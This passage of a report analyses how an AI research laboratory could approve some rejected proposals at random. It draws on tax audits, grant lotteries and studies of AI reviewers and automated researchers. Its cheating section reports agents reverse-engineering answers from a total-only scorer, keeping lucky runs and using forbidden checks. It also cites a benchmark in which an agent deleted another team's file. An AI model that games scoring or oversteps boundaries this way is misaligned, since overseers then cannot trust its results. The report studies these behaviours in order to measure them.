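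With so few matching cases, the lender often still chose the wrong policy from the four available. The randomized decisions identified the best one in 6 to 13 of 20 runs, depending on the conditions and the method, and the ordinary records did so in 8 to 16. When Prado and colleagues counted the cash received and collectors acted on hidden information, the ordinary records almost never identified the best policy, while the randomized decisions did in 4 to 7 of 20 runs. An unbiased estimate can therefore be too noisy to improve a decision between close alternatives. A laboratory with 40 results a quarter should expect the same difficulty if it tries to compare several approval rules.

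### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does two kinds of audit. It picks about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, within groups based on income and claimed credits, and checks them almost line by line to estimate how much tax people underreport. It also audits suspicious-looking returns to collect money, but doesn't use those results in the estimate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to find out whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

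Their algorithm, adaptive bin sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much unreported tax an audit of each return would find. The algorithm converts each prediction $r$ into a risk score, using a formula such as $e^{\alpha r}$, and groups returns with similar scores. For each audit, it picks a group with probability proportional to its average score, then picks a return at random within the group. Because every return has a known probability of selection, the agency can use the Horvitz-Thompson formula to estimate underreporting across all returns.

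Suppose an agency has 600 audits and three groups of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 returns, with average scores of 1, 3 and 6. The riskiest group then gets 60% of the audits, or 360, so each return in it has an 18% chance of selection, and each audited return counts about 5.6 times in the estimate. The safest group gets about 60 audits, so each return has a 1.2% chance of selection, and each audited return counts about 83 times. Raising $\alpha$ moves more audits to the riskiest returns, which brings in more money but makes the estimate noisier. The agency can also set a minimum probability for each group to limit the largest weights.

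Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year the algorithm could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. The researchers knew the outcome for every return, so they could compare each estimate with the true average. They repeated the test 20 times with different subsets of the data. In the table, bias is the average error as a percentage of the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the error across the repetitions.

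| Method | Unreported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
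| Adaptive bin sampling, set for accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Audits chosen by adaptive bin sampling found only 5% to 7% less tax than audits of the highest predictions, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The method also did better than setting aside a separate random sample, as the laboratory in the earlier example would do with 16 of its 40 places. For about the same revenue, adaptive bin sampling reduced the spread from 37% to 31%, and giving up another $1 million reduced it to about 25%. A laboratory that can track unequal probabilities may therefore get more from one weighted draw than from two separate ones.

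The most accurate method overall was nevertheless biased. When bias and spread are combined, the model that learned from a mixture of targeted and random audits had a typical error of about 10%, compared with 25% to 31% for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues argue that biased estimates are unacceptable for many public agencies, which need a guarantee that holds whether or not the model is good. A laboratory making an internal decision could accept some bias in exchange for less noise, but it wouldn't know how large the bias was because, unlike the researchers, it has no results for the proposals it didn't run. Correcting a model's forecasts with results from randomly approved projects, as described earlier, would keep the guarantee and remove some of the noise.

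The tax model could also use 500 numbers from each return, in the same format for every taxpayer, to predict an amount that auditors could then check. A model of research proposals would lack this advantage.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. More than half of the random audits found less than $200, compared with about 37% of audits of the returns with the highest predictions. In a laboratory, the equivalent burden would fall on staff who have to work on projects their overseers rejected.

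### Lotteries among good proposals

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy among the research funders that now award some grants by lot. It explains that most such funders set a minimum standard and draw at random from all the proposals that meet it. The paper argues that this can fund a weaker proposal while turning down one that is clearly better.

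A laboratory has a more basic reason not to copy this design. Suppose its overseers shortlisted 400 of 1,000 proposals and ran 200 of them, chosen by lot. The results would show how well the whole shortlist would have done, but the laboratory would learn nothing about the 600 proposals its overseers rejected on merit.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its fellows first check the quality of the proposal, the applicant's track record, the methods, the timetable and the costs, and every application that passes enters the draw. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy received over 1,200 applications and made 244 awards of up to £10,000. About 60% of applications passed the check in earlier rounds, so roughly a third of those in the draw probably won.

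The lottery was meant to reduce assessors' work, but it also attracted more applicants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants grew by about 70%, from around 600 before the lottery to over 1,100 in the latest round reported. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programs and estimates that about 500 more people now apply each year because of the switch.

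The rules at least prevent anyone from entering many times. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* lets each person apply once per round and resubmit a failed proposal once, after waiting at least a full round. Without such limits, an AI system could improve its chances in a lottery just by submitting more proposals.

The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because many of the grants last two years and it is too early to judge the research. Its evaluators will compare the careers of applicants who won the draw with those of applicants who lost. This comparison will measure how a grant affects a researcher's career, but not whether the assessors were right about the 40% of applications that failed the check.

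New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which provide NZ$150,000 for unusual ideas that could transform a field. Three reviewers decide whether each anonymous application is potentially transformative and viable (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*). If at least two say yes, staff enter it in a spreadsheet that gives it a random number. Between 2013 and 2019, the reviewers turned down 308 of 394 applications. Of the 86 that entered the draw, 56 won and 30 lost.

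*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) reports on 88 of the researchers who reached the draw, followed for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The effect on publications could therefore be anything from a one-third reduction to an increase of nearly 40%. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, the health economics center at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept. A larger trial would measure the value of a grant more precisely, but it would still provide no evidence about the 308 applications that the reviewers turned down.

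The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals directly and uses a lottery only for those rated just below. This resembles a tie-breaker design, except that proposals in the lower bands have no chance. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’*, an analysis of four funding rounds in 2023 and 2024, examined whether the lottery made awards fairer. The effects were small and often not statistically significant. An average draw would have left a gap of about 12 percentage points between the success rates of white applicants and others. The actual draw left a gap of about 9 points, near the favorable end of what chance could produce, so the council could easily have mistaken luck for an effect of the new system.

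According to the analysis, a lottery also can't correct bias in the ratings that decide who enters it. Even a draw among all proposals that reviewers considered fundable would have done little to close the gaps. Likewise, random approval can't correct bias in the hazard screening that comes before it.

One German funder held its lottery before review, reversing the usual order. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* describes a program that asked for outlines of no more than 1,500 characters, checked that they were eligible and drew 500 at random. Only those applicants then wrote full proposals for reviewers to assess. This lottery included ideas that the reviewers would have disliked, but they could still reject those ideas afterwards, so it produced no results for rejected projects either.

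### How long a proper trial would take

A funder would need a large trial to find out whether lotteries lead to better research than committees. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through an example based on a British program that evaluates medical treatments. The example assumes that a lottery succeeds if it raises the benefit to patients by 0.4 standard deviations. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the funder would need 264 completed studies, half chosen by lottery and half by committee.

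If one application in five received funding, the trial would need 1,320 applications. Four panels, each meeting three times a year, might supply 180 suitable applications annually, so allocating the grants alone would take more than seven years. The research and its adoption by doctors would take about another ten years, so the funder would have its answer in year 17 at the earliest. Stafford and colleagues conclude that funders should work together on such trials and perhaps choose outcomes they can measure sooner.

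The comparison would still be between two ways of choosing among acceptable proposals. To test rejections as well, a funder would have to give money to projects its reviewers had advised against, which is hard to justify to taxpayers or donors.

### Rejected research that went ahead anyway

Funders occasionally support rejected proposals for other reasons. When a federal stimulus program gave the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money, the institute funded 165 projects that had scored too low to qualify under its normal rules, alongside 458 that had qualified (Wang, 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*). The lower-scoring projects had smaller budgets and less time, but researchers found no clear difference in citations per million dollars.

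This is some of the best evidence that funders reject good research, but a random draw would have provided stronger evidence. The 165 projects weren't a random sample of everything the institute had turned down, so their results can't be generalized to the rest. The lack of a clear difference between the two groups also doesn't prove that they were equally good.

Wang's own study uses papers instead of proposals. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, and many of the papers it rejects later appear elsewhere and collect citations. Wang asked which of 10,625 rejected papers the conference should have accepted with room for 10% more. The papers with the highest average scores had a mean citation percentile 7.75 points higher than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. The papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random selection, to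 within 5 points.

The result weakens the case for golden tickets, which let one reviewer approve a proposal that the others would reject. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of them. For a laboratory, the result suggests that the overseers' average score still contains useful information about proposals they have rejected. This supports giving near misses a higher approval probability more than it supports letting a single overseer approve a favorite.

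Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and citations measure attention as much as quality. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which already contained their results, while a research proposal has no results until somebody carries it out.

### What carries over to AI research

The table compares the conditions under which each field can learn from cases chosen by chance.

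| Field | Cases chosen by chance | Wait for an outcome | What a bad case costs | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments (Stripe's illustration) | 5,000 per million charges | About 60 days | The price of a purchase | A cardholder's dispute |
| Lending (Kreditech) | 1,967 loans | The term of a small loan | The unpaid money | Repayment |
| Tax audits (test on past data) | 600 a year | About a year | Staff time and a burden on the taxpayer | An auditor's findings |
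| Explorer Grants | 56 grants in seven years | Several years | Up to NZ$150,000 | Publications and citations |
| AI research (basic example) | 40 projects a quarter | Depends on the project | Compute and staff time | A grader's verdict |

Stripe's method works well mainly because the company has so many cases. With 5,000 outcomes, it could estimate the share of blocked charges that are legitimate to within about 1 percentage point. A laboratory with 40 outcomes could only place the equivalent share between 7% and 29%, and collecting 5,000 at 40 a quarter would take 31 years. The laboratory should therefore copy Stripe's record-keeping but not its steeply falling approval probabilities.

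AI research has an advantage over human grants in speed. The trial that Stafford and colleagues describe needs 132 projects chosen by lottery, which a laboratory could run in ten months at 40 a quarter. The laboratory also wouldn't have to wait for doctors to adopt a treatment before judging most of the results. It could answer in about a year a question that would take a public funder 17 years, if its projects are short and it is willing to judge them soon after they finish.

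Those early judgments often depend on a grader's opinion, so they are less reliable than the outcomes that payment companies and lenders use. A borrower either repays or doesn't, whatever the lender expected. Grant researchers partly avoid this problem by counting citations, but citations take years to accumulate and are a poor measure of whether a result is correct.

A charge or a loan also needs no further work once approved, whereas a randomly approved project needs a fair try from the people or AI agents who carry it out. Success rates from payments and lending therefore measure the quality of the original decision more directly than a laboratory's results would.

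Stripe can safely let through even its most suspicious charges occasionally, because the most it can lose on each is roughly the price of the purchase. A laboratory can similarly limit the compute a failed project uses, but it can't always limit the harm a project might do.

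## Experiments: how well proposals are judged and what happens when they are carried out

The better overseers are at judging proposals, the more successful projects random approval loses. In the basic example, about 200 of 1,000 proposals would succeed, and overseers approve 200. If they chose no better than chance, approved and rejected proposals would both succeed 20% of the time, and replacing 40 approved projects with 40 random rejects would lose no successes on average. If they chose perfectly, the same replacement would lose 40 successes, because every rejected proposal would fail. The overseers in the example are somewhere in between, approving 40% of the proposals that would succeed and 15% of those that would fail. Recent experiments give some idea of how well real reviewers judge proposals. Several test only whether reviewers agree with one another, but in a few, researchers carried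 out the proposals to see who was right.

### Whether experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers prefer the same proposal. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, and the team discarded the vague questions and added some of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of the 45 resulting questions, or 135 in all.

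Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated these proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. Four researchers worked on each question, first rating alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

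Before any discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 59% among preferences they held with strong confidence. After discussion, overall agreement fell slightly to 49%, but it was 68% among preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence. Reaching 68% therefore took both discussion and selecting for strong confidence. That figure comes from just 65 comparisons, so it could easily be several points too high or too low.

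The final benchmark contains the 92 clearest pairs of proposals, in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement on these pairs at 77% by giving each proposal a score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, then checking whether the same proposal scored higher. For 50 of the 92 pairs, somebody outside the discussion had scored both proposals, and agreement on those was 83%.

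The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to.

Nobody carried out any of these proposals, so the figures measure how often reviewers agree, not how often they are right. But low agreement puts a rough limit on accuracy. If two reviewers each pick the better proposal with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, or less if they share misconceptions. The overseers in the basic example are about as accurate. Given one proposal that would succeed and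 one that would fail, they would pick the right one 62.5% of the time if they tossed a coin whenever they would treat both alike. Many of the pairs in the experiment were probably close in quality, though, which makes the researchers look worse than they would on a mixture of good and bad ideas.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A laboratory can fix mistakes like these by having overseers talk before they reject a proposal, which takes far fewer resources than running projects. But the largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Carrying out the project will often settle these disagreements, even when more discussion might not.

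### AI models as reviewers

A laboratory with thousands of proposals would probably let AI models do some of the rejecting. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize proposals with flawed methods. The researchers began with 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and kept those whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed about whether the methods were sound. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 flawed, which the researchers showed to twelve models.

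With ordinary instructions, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the flawed ones. Telling them to assume that a proposal was flawed unless it was clearly strong mostly made them reject more proposals of both kinds. They then approved only 19.9% of the flawed proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones.

Applying these rates to the basic batch of 1,000 proposals, and treating a sound proposal as one that would succeed, gives the following comparison.

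| Reviewer | Approved | Success rate of approved | Successes among rejected | Success rate of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, ordinary instructions | 776 | 24% | 16 | 7% |
| Models, strict instructions | 232 | 31% | 128 | 17% |
| Overseers in the basic example | 200 | 40% | 120 | 15% |

The lenient models miss very few good proposals, but a laboratory that can run only 200 projects can't use a filter that passes 776. The strict models pass a manageable number but reject almost two-thirds of the good proposals, so a laboratory that uses one has a strong reason to sample the rejected proposals.

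The wording of the instructions also affected some models far more than others. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve models with ordinary instructions, but it rejected every proposal with the strict ones. A laboratory that rewrites its reviewer's instructions therefore changes which proposals are rejected, and results from an earlier draw may no longer describe the rejected group.

The labels in this benchmark are also opinions. The conference reviewers had seen complete papers, including the results, so they may have noticed problems that weren't visible in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. Newer models may do better, since the strongest ones tested date from early 2026. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected over 6,000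 expert votes on research proposals, 14 AI judges matched the experts' overall preference between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already scored. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human researchers had written 19. All 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Each participant chose preferred topics from a list of seven, then received a random idea on one of those topics without learning whether a person or a machine had written it. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing who had written the idea.

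| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score of AI ideas fell by 1.98 points and that of human ideas by 0.63. AI ideas had been ahead on all four measures and ended up behind on all four. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the difference between the two falls was too large to be.

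One reason is that people who read a proposal often assume the method will work. After the experiments, reviewers could see that it hadn't, and they could also see missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals had impressed readers with ambitious plans that weren't practical. Six of them included studies with human evaluators, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out doesn't change the conclusions.

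For a laboratory deciding what to reject, whether early scores predict final ones matters more than how far scores fall on average. If every AI idea lost two points, overseers could subtract two points in advance and still choose the best proposals. But early scores predicted final ones very poorly. The correlation between early and final overall scores, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none, was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that sounded most exciting tended to score slightly lower in the end.

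These correlations are imprecise. With 24 AI projects, the 95% confidence interval for the overall score's correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so early scores may be of some use. Each final score also averages the opinions of only four or five reviewers, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation toward zero. Still, nothing in the results suggests that experts can reliably pick out the good ideas in advance. If they can't do so at all, rejecting the lowest-scoring proposals is no better than rejecting proposals at random, and random approval doesn't reduce the number of successes.

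This experiment comes closest to random approval of any so far in which people carried out the ideas. Experts scored the ideas first, and participants were then randomly assigned ideas instead of choosing the ones they liked best. Ideas with poor initial scores therefore got a proper trial, which ordinary review would have denied them. Hiding where the ideas came from also helped keep participants' effort equal.

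Nobody in the study approved or rejected anything, which is the main difference. The study randomized to compare AI ideas with human ones, so it doesn't provide a success rate for proposals that a particular group of overseers turned down. The ideas were also supposed to be feasible within three months, which excludes many that a laboratory would reject as too expensive. The researchers ended one project because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing most of the method. In a random draw, the laboratory would have to keep that project in the sample and record it as a failure, because some of the other rejected proposals are presumably just as vague.

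### Running whole batches of AI ideas

Those 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of skilled work. AI agents can now carry out small experiments much faster, so some researchers run everything a model proposes. Earlier projects usually had people select which proposals to run. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), for example, the system generated 136 ideas for one line of work, and the researchers chose one that suited their dataset.

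Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system turns each idea into code, runs it and records the score. They tried it on teaching a small model to solve mathematics questions and on training a small language model more quickly. They first took 50 ideas from each of three AI models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics problem to run and produce a result. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas, only 42% did. If a laboratory recorded the rest as failed proposals, it would blame many of them for the limits of the agent that implemented them. This problem may be shrinking. In a later experiment by another team, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 scored nearly the same with both models. Those ideas were mostly precise, and the few large differences came from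 vague instructions or runs that went wrong.

Si, Yang and colleagues then let each model propose hundreds more ideas, using the results of earlier ones. GPT-5's new algorithms for the mathematics problem averaged 44.5% accuracy, below the 48.0% the researchers got by changing nothing. But its best algorithm reached 60.0%, and the best from any model reached 69.4%. A laboratory that tested a small random sample of these ideas would mostly have seen worse results, and it would probably have missed the best ideas.

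The researchers also tried training a model to propose ideas that score well. The average score rose but the best score didn't, because the model learned to repeat itself. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of two simple modifications, and by the end 119 were. A laboratory that trained its AI system to improve its track record might likewise get a higher success rate from less useful proposals.

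When every idea in a batch has a result, researchers can also check how well models predict those results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and run 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, of which 269 produced usable data. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted in 82% of cases whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions explained 49% of the variation in results overall, 94% on one task but only 39% on another.

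With the correction described earlier, forecasts that good would make 40 randomly approved projects about as informative as 78 without forecasts. A laboratory shouldn't count on a gain that large, because these were small changes to existing programs and the forecasters could read the code. The researchers had also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which probably produced a wider spread of results than sincere proposals would. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which ideas to run first but can't replace running them.

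Records of past results can improve such forecasts. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked models which of two ideas would do better on a given benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model reached 77.1% after training on the results of more than 10,000 such pairs. But those results came from published papers, and researchers rarely publish ideas that fail, so this record is selective too.

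### Automated alignment researchers

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship program come closer to the research that a safety-minded laboratory would want to automate. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training data. The problem imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

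Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents had some advantages, since they could invent new methods and check their score as often as they liked.

Wen and colleagues also report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. As overseers, the researchers might well have rejected those directions. But Wen and colleagues don't report how many directions the researchers had expected to fail or how many of those did fail, so the rate of mistaken rejections is unknown. If the researchers had recorded a forecast for each direction before the agents started, the study would also have been a small test of human judgment.

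The agents did much worse when they had to start from specific ideas written in advance than when they had only a vague direction. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents without a fixed plan could drop them early. A laboratory that approves rejected proposals at random therefore has to decide whether the projects must follow those proposals closely or may change course as results come in. Following them closely tests the proposals themselves, while changing course tests the general direction and will probably succeed more often. The laboratory can choose either, but it has to apply the same rule to the projects its overseers approve.

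Whether a project counts as a success also depends on when testing stops. This one would count as a clear success on the original benchmark. Its best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked only on mathematics. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented the method poorly.

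The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers ten alignment failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, saw the score and tried again. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, but no person chose which methods to run. The agents tried 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

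For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above the true value. A success rate from random approval doesn't have this bias, because projects are drawn before anyone knows their results.

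Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human judgment about where to start seems to add little on problems where an agent can test a method in half an hour. It may add more where each attempt takes weeks, because a bad choice is then harder to recover from.

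Nobody asked the 28 researchers which of the agents' 1,601 methods they would have rejected, but a similar test is still possible. Before training, the agents wrote a short paper about each method, with no results in it. A laboratory could have its overseers read a random sample of these papers and approve or reject each one, then use the existing scores to measure how often they were wrong. This would require no new projects. The test would cover only methods that an agent had already picked as its best option, on problems with a clear score.

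### What cheating does to outcome labels

An agent can also earn a success label by cheating. In the April study, the scoring program reported only a total, so agents worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total rose. They also trained from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which worked, although they were supposed to learn this from the weak model's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after they blocked them, agents found new ones.

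The August study had stronger safeguards, including hidden tests and a check of the code before each run. Its monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent had just rerun the same model to try for a luckier score. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem. Even methods that didn't cheat could have side effects that the tests missed. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, and the check on general ability was too coarse to rule out drops of up to about 11 points.

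*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 25-scenario test that the safety company Gray Swan uses to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or oversteps a clear boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows very large differences between models.

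The table applies some of these rates to the 800 rejected proposals in the basic example, of which 120 would really succeed. It assumes that agents cheat at the listed rate on the 680 that would fail, and that graders record every case of cheating as a success.

| Model carrying out the projects | Cheating rate | Recorded successes among 800 rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 |
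| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 148 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 174 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 466 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 547 |

Graders would catch some of this, so the last column is pessimistic in that respect. But research projects offer more ways to cheat than most office tasks. Monitors also miss some cases, which is why Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its measured rates as lower bounds. In its tests of cybersecurity skills, five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

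Cheating also distorts the comparison between approved and rejected proposals. Most of the distortion comes from projects that would otherwise fail, since a project that would succeed honestly gains nothing from a false success, and such failures are more common among rejected proposals. With an 8% cheating rate, the success rate rises from 40% to about 45% for approved proposals and from 15% to about 22% for rejected ones. The smaller gap makes the overseers look worse at choosing proposals than they are. Graders who are lenient toward persuasive work would have the opposite effect, but a laboratory can't assume that the two cancel out.

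Changing the model that carries out projects can look like a change in the proposals. If the laboratory replaced Gemini 4 Neon with GPT-6.2 Astra, its estimate of missed successes could fall from 174 to 125 even though the overseers and the proposals stayed the same. The laboratory should therefore use the same model for approved and randomly drawn projects within a quarter, and rerun a few old projects whenever it switches models. It can also test every apparent success on data that the agents have never been able to query, as Wen and colleagues advise.

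### Who should run the draw

Since agents can propose and carry out the projects, a laboratory might also let them decide which rejected proposals to try. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested how well models make a similar choice. In their simulated laboratory, an agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Each measurement is slightly noisy, so the agent has to decide when to try a new candidate and when to measure a promising one again.

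On a computer-generated set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements to re-measure candidates. Three of the five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, used 75% to 94% of theirs this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often made its final choice after measuring that candidate once. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than a basic script that tries small changes to its current best. Results on real protein data were more mixed, and GPT-6.1 Sol may have beaten that script on one of the two datasets.

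The models that repeated themselves too often seem to have run out of new candidates to suggest. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried ones, they repeated themselves less, and on one protein dataset two of them made much better choices. A laboratory's rejected proposals already form such a list, so its agents might do better than the tested models. Those models also had no tools and no memory beyond a record of earlier measurements.

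A laboratory can make this choice without an agent, using a short program that draws 40 proposals from 800 at random and logs the probabilities. If an agent picked them according to its own preferences, nobody would know the approval probabilities that the estimate depends on. An agent whose autonomy depended on the result would also have an incentive to choose the proposals most likely to succeed.

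Repeating experiments is also less useful in a random draw of proposals than in a search for one winner. With 40 runs, carrying out 40 different proposals once gives a more precise success rate than carrying out 20 twice, because results vary between proposals as well as between runs of the same proposal. The laboratory should save repeats for a surprising success that it plans to build on.

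## Laboratory records: what AI-run projects cost and which ones get run

A short program can draw 40 proposals with very little computing, but the laboratory then has to carry them out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much work their AI agents do, how often it succeeds and what the computing power is used for. These figures help to estimate the resources random approval would require, and show how much a success rate depends on which cases people include.

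### Spending and experiments at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 worth of agents' work a day, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's September report. Both figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, which may differ considerably from OpenAI's own costs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly.

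Use then rose quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's second report, published in November. In October the median was $2,400 a day, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, up 105%. Emberson found a similar trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more research.

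OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI has only tracked it since January 2025 and its computing power grew a lot in that time. The September report counts the experiments people ran but not the ideas they rejected, so outsiders can't use it to calculate an acceptance rate.

### Success on delegated tasks

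OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. It groups tasks by how long a person would need.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase can't be attributed to better agents alone.

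The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a laboratory delegated only these two kinds of task, its overall success rate would be 36% with monitoring at 20% of the tasks and 57% with monitoring at 60%. That 21-point rise, with no improvement in the agents, is nearly as large as the rise OpenAI reported for each group.

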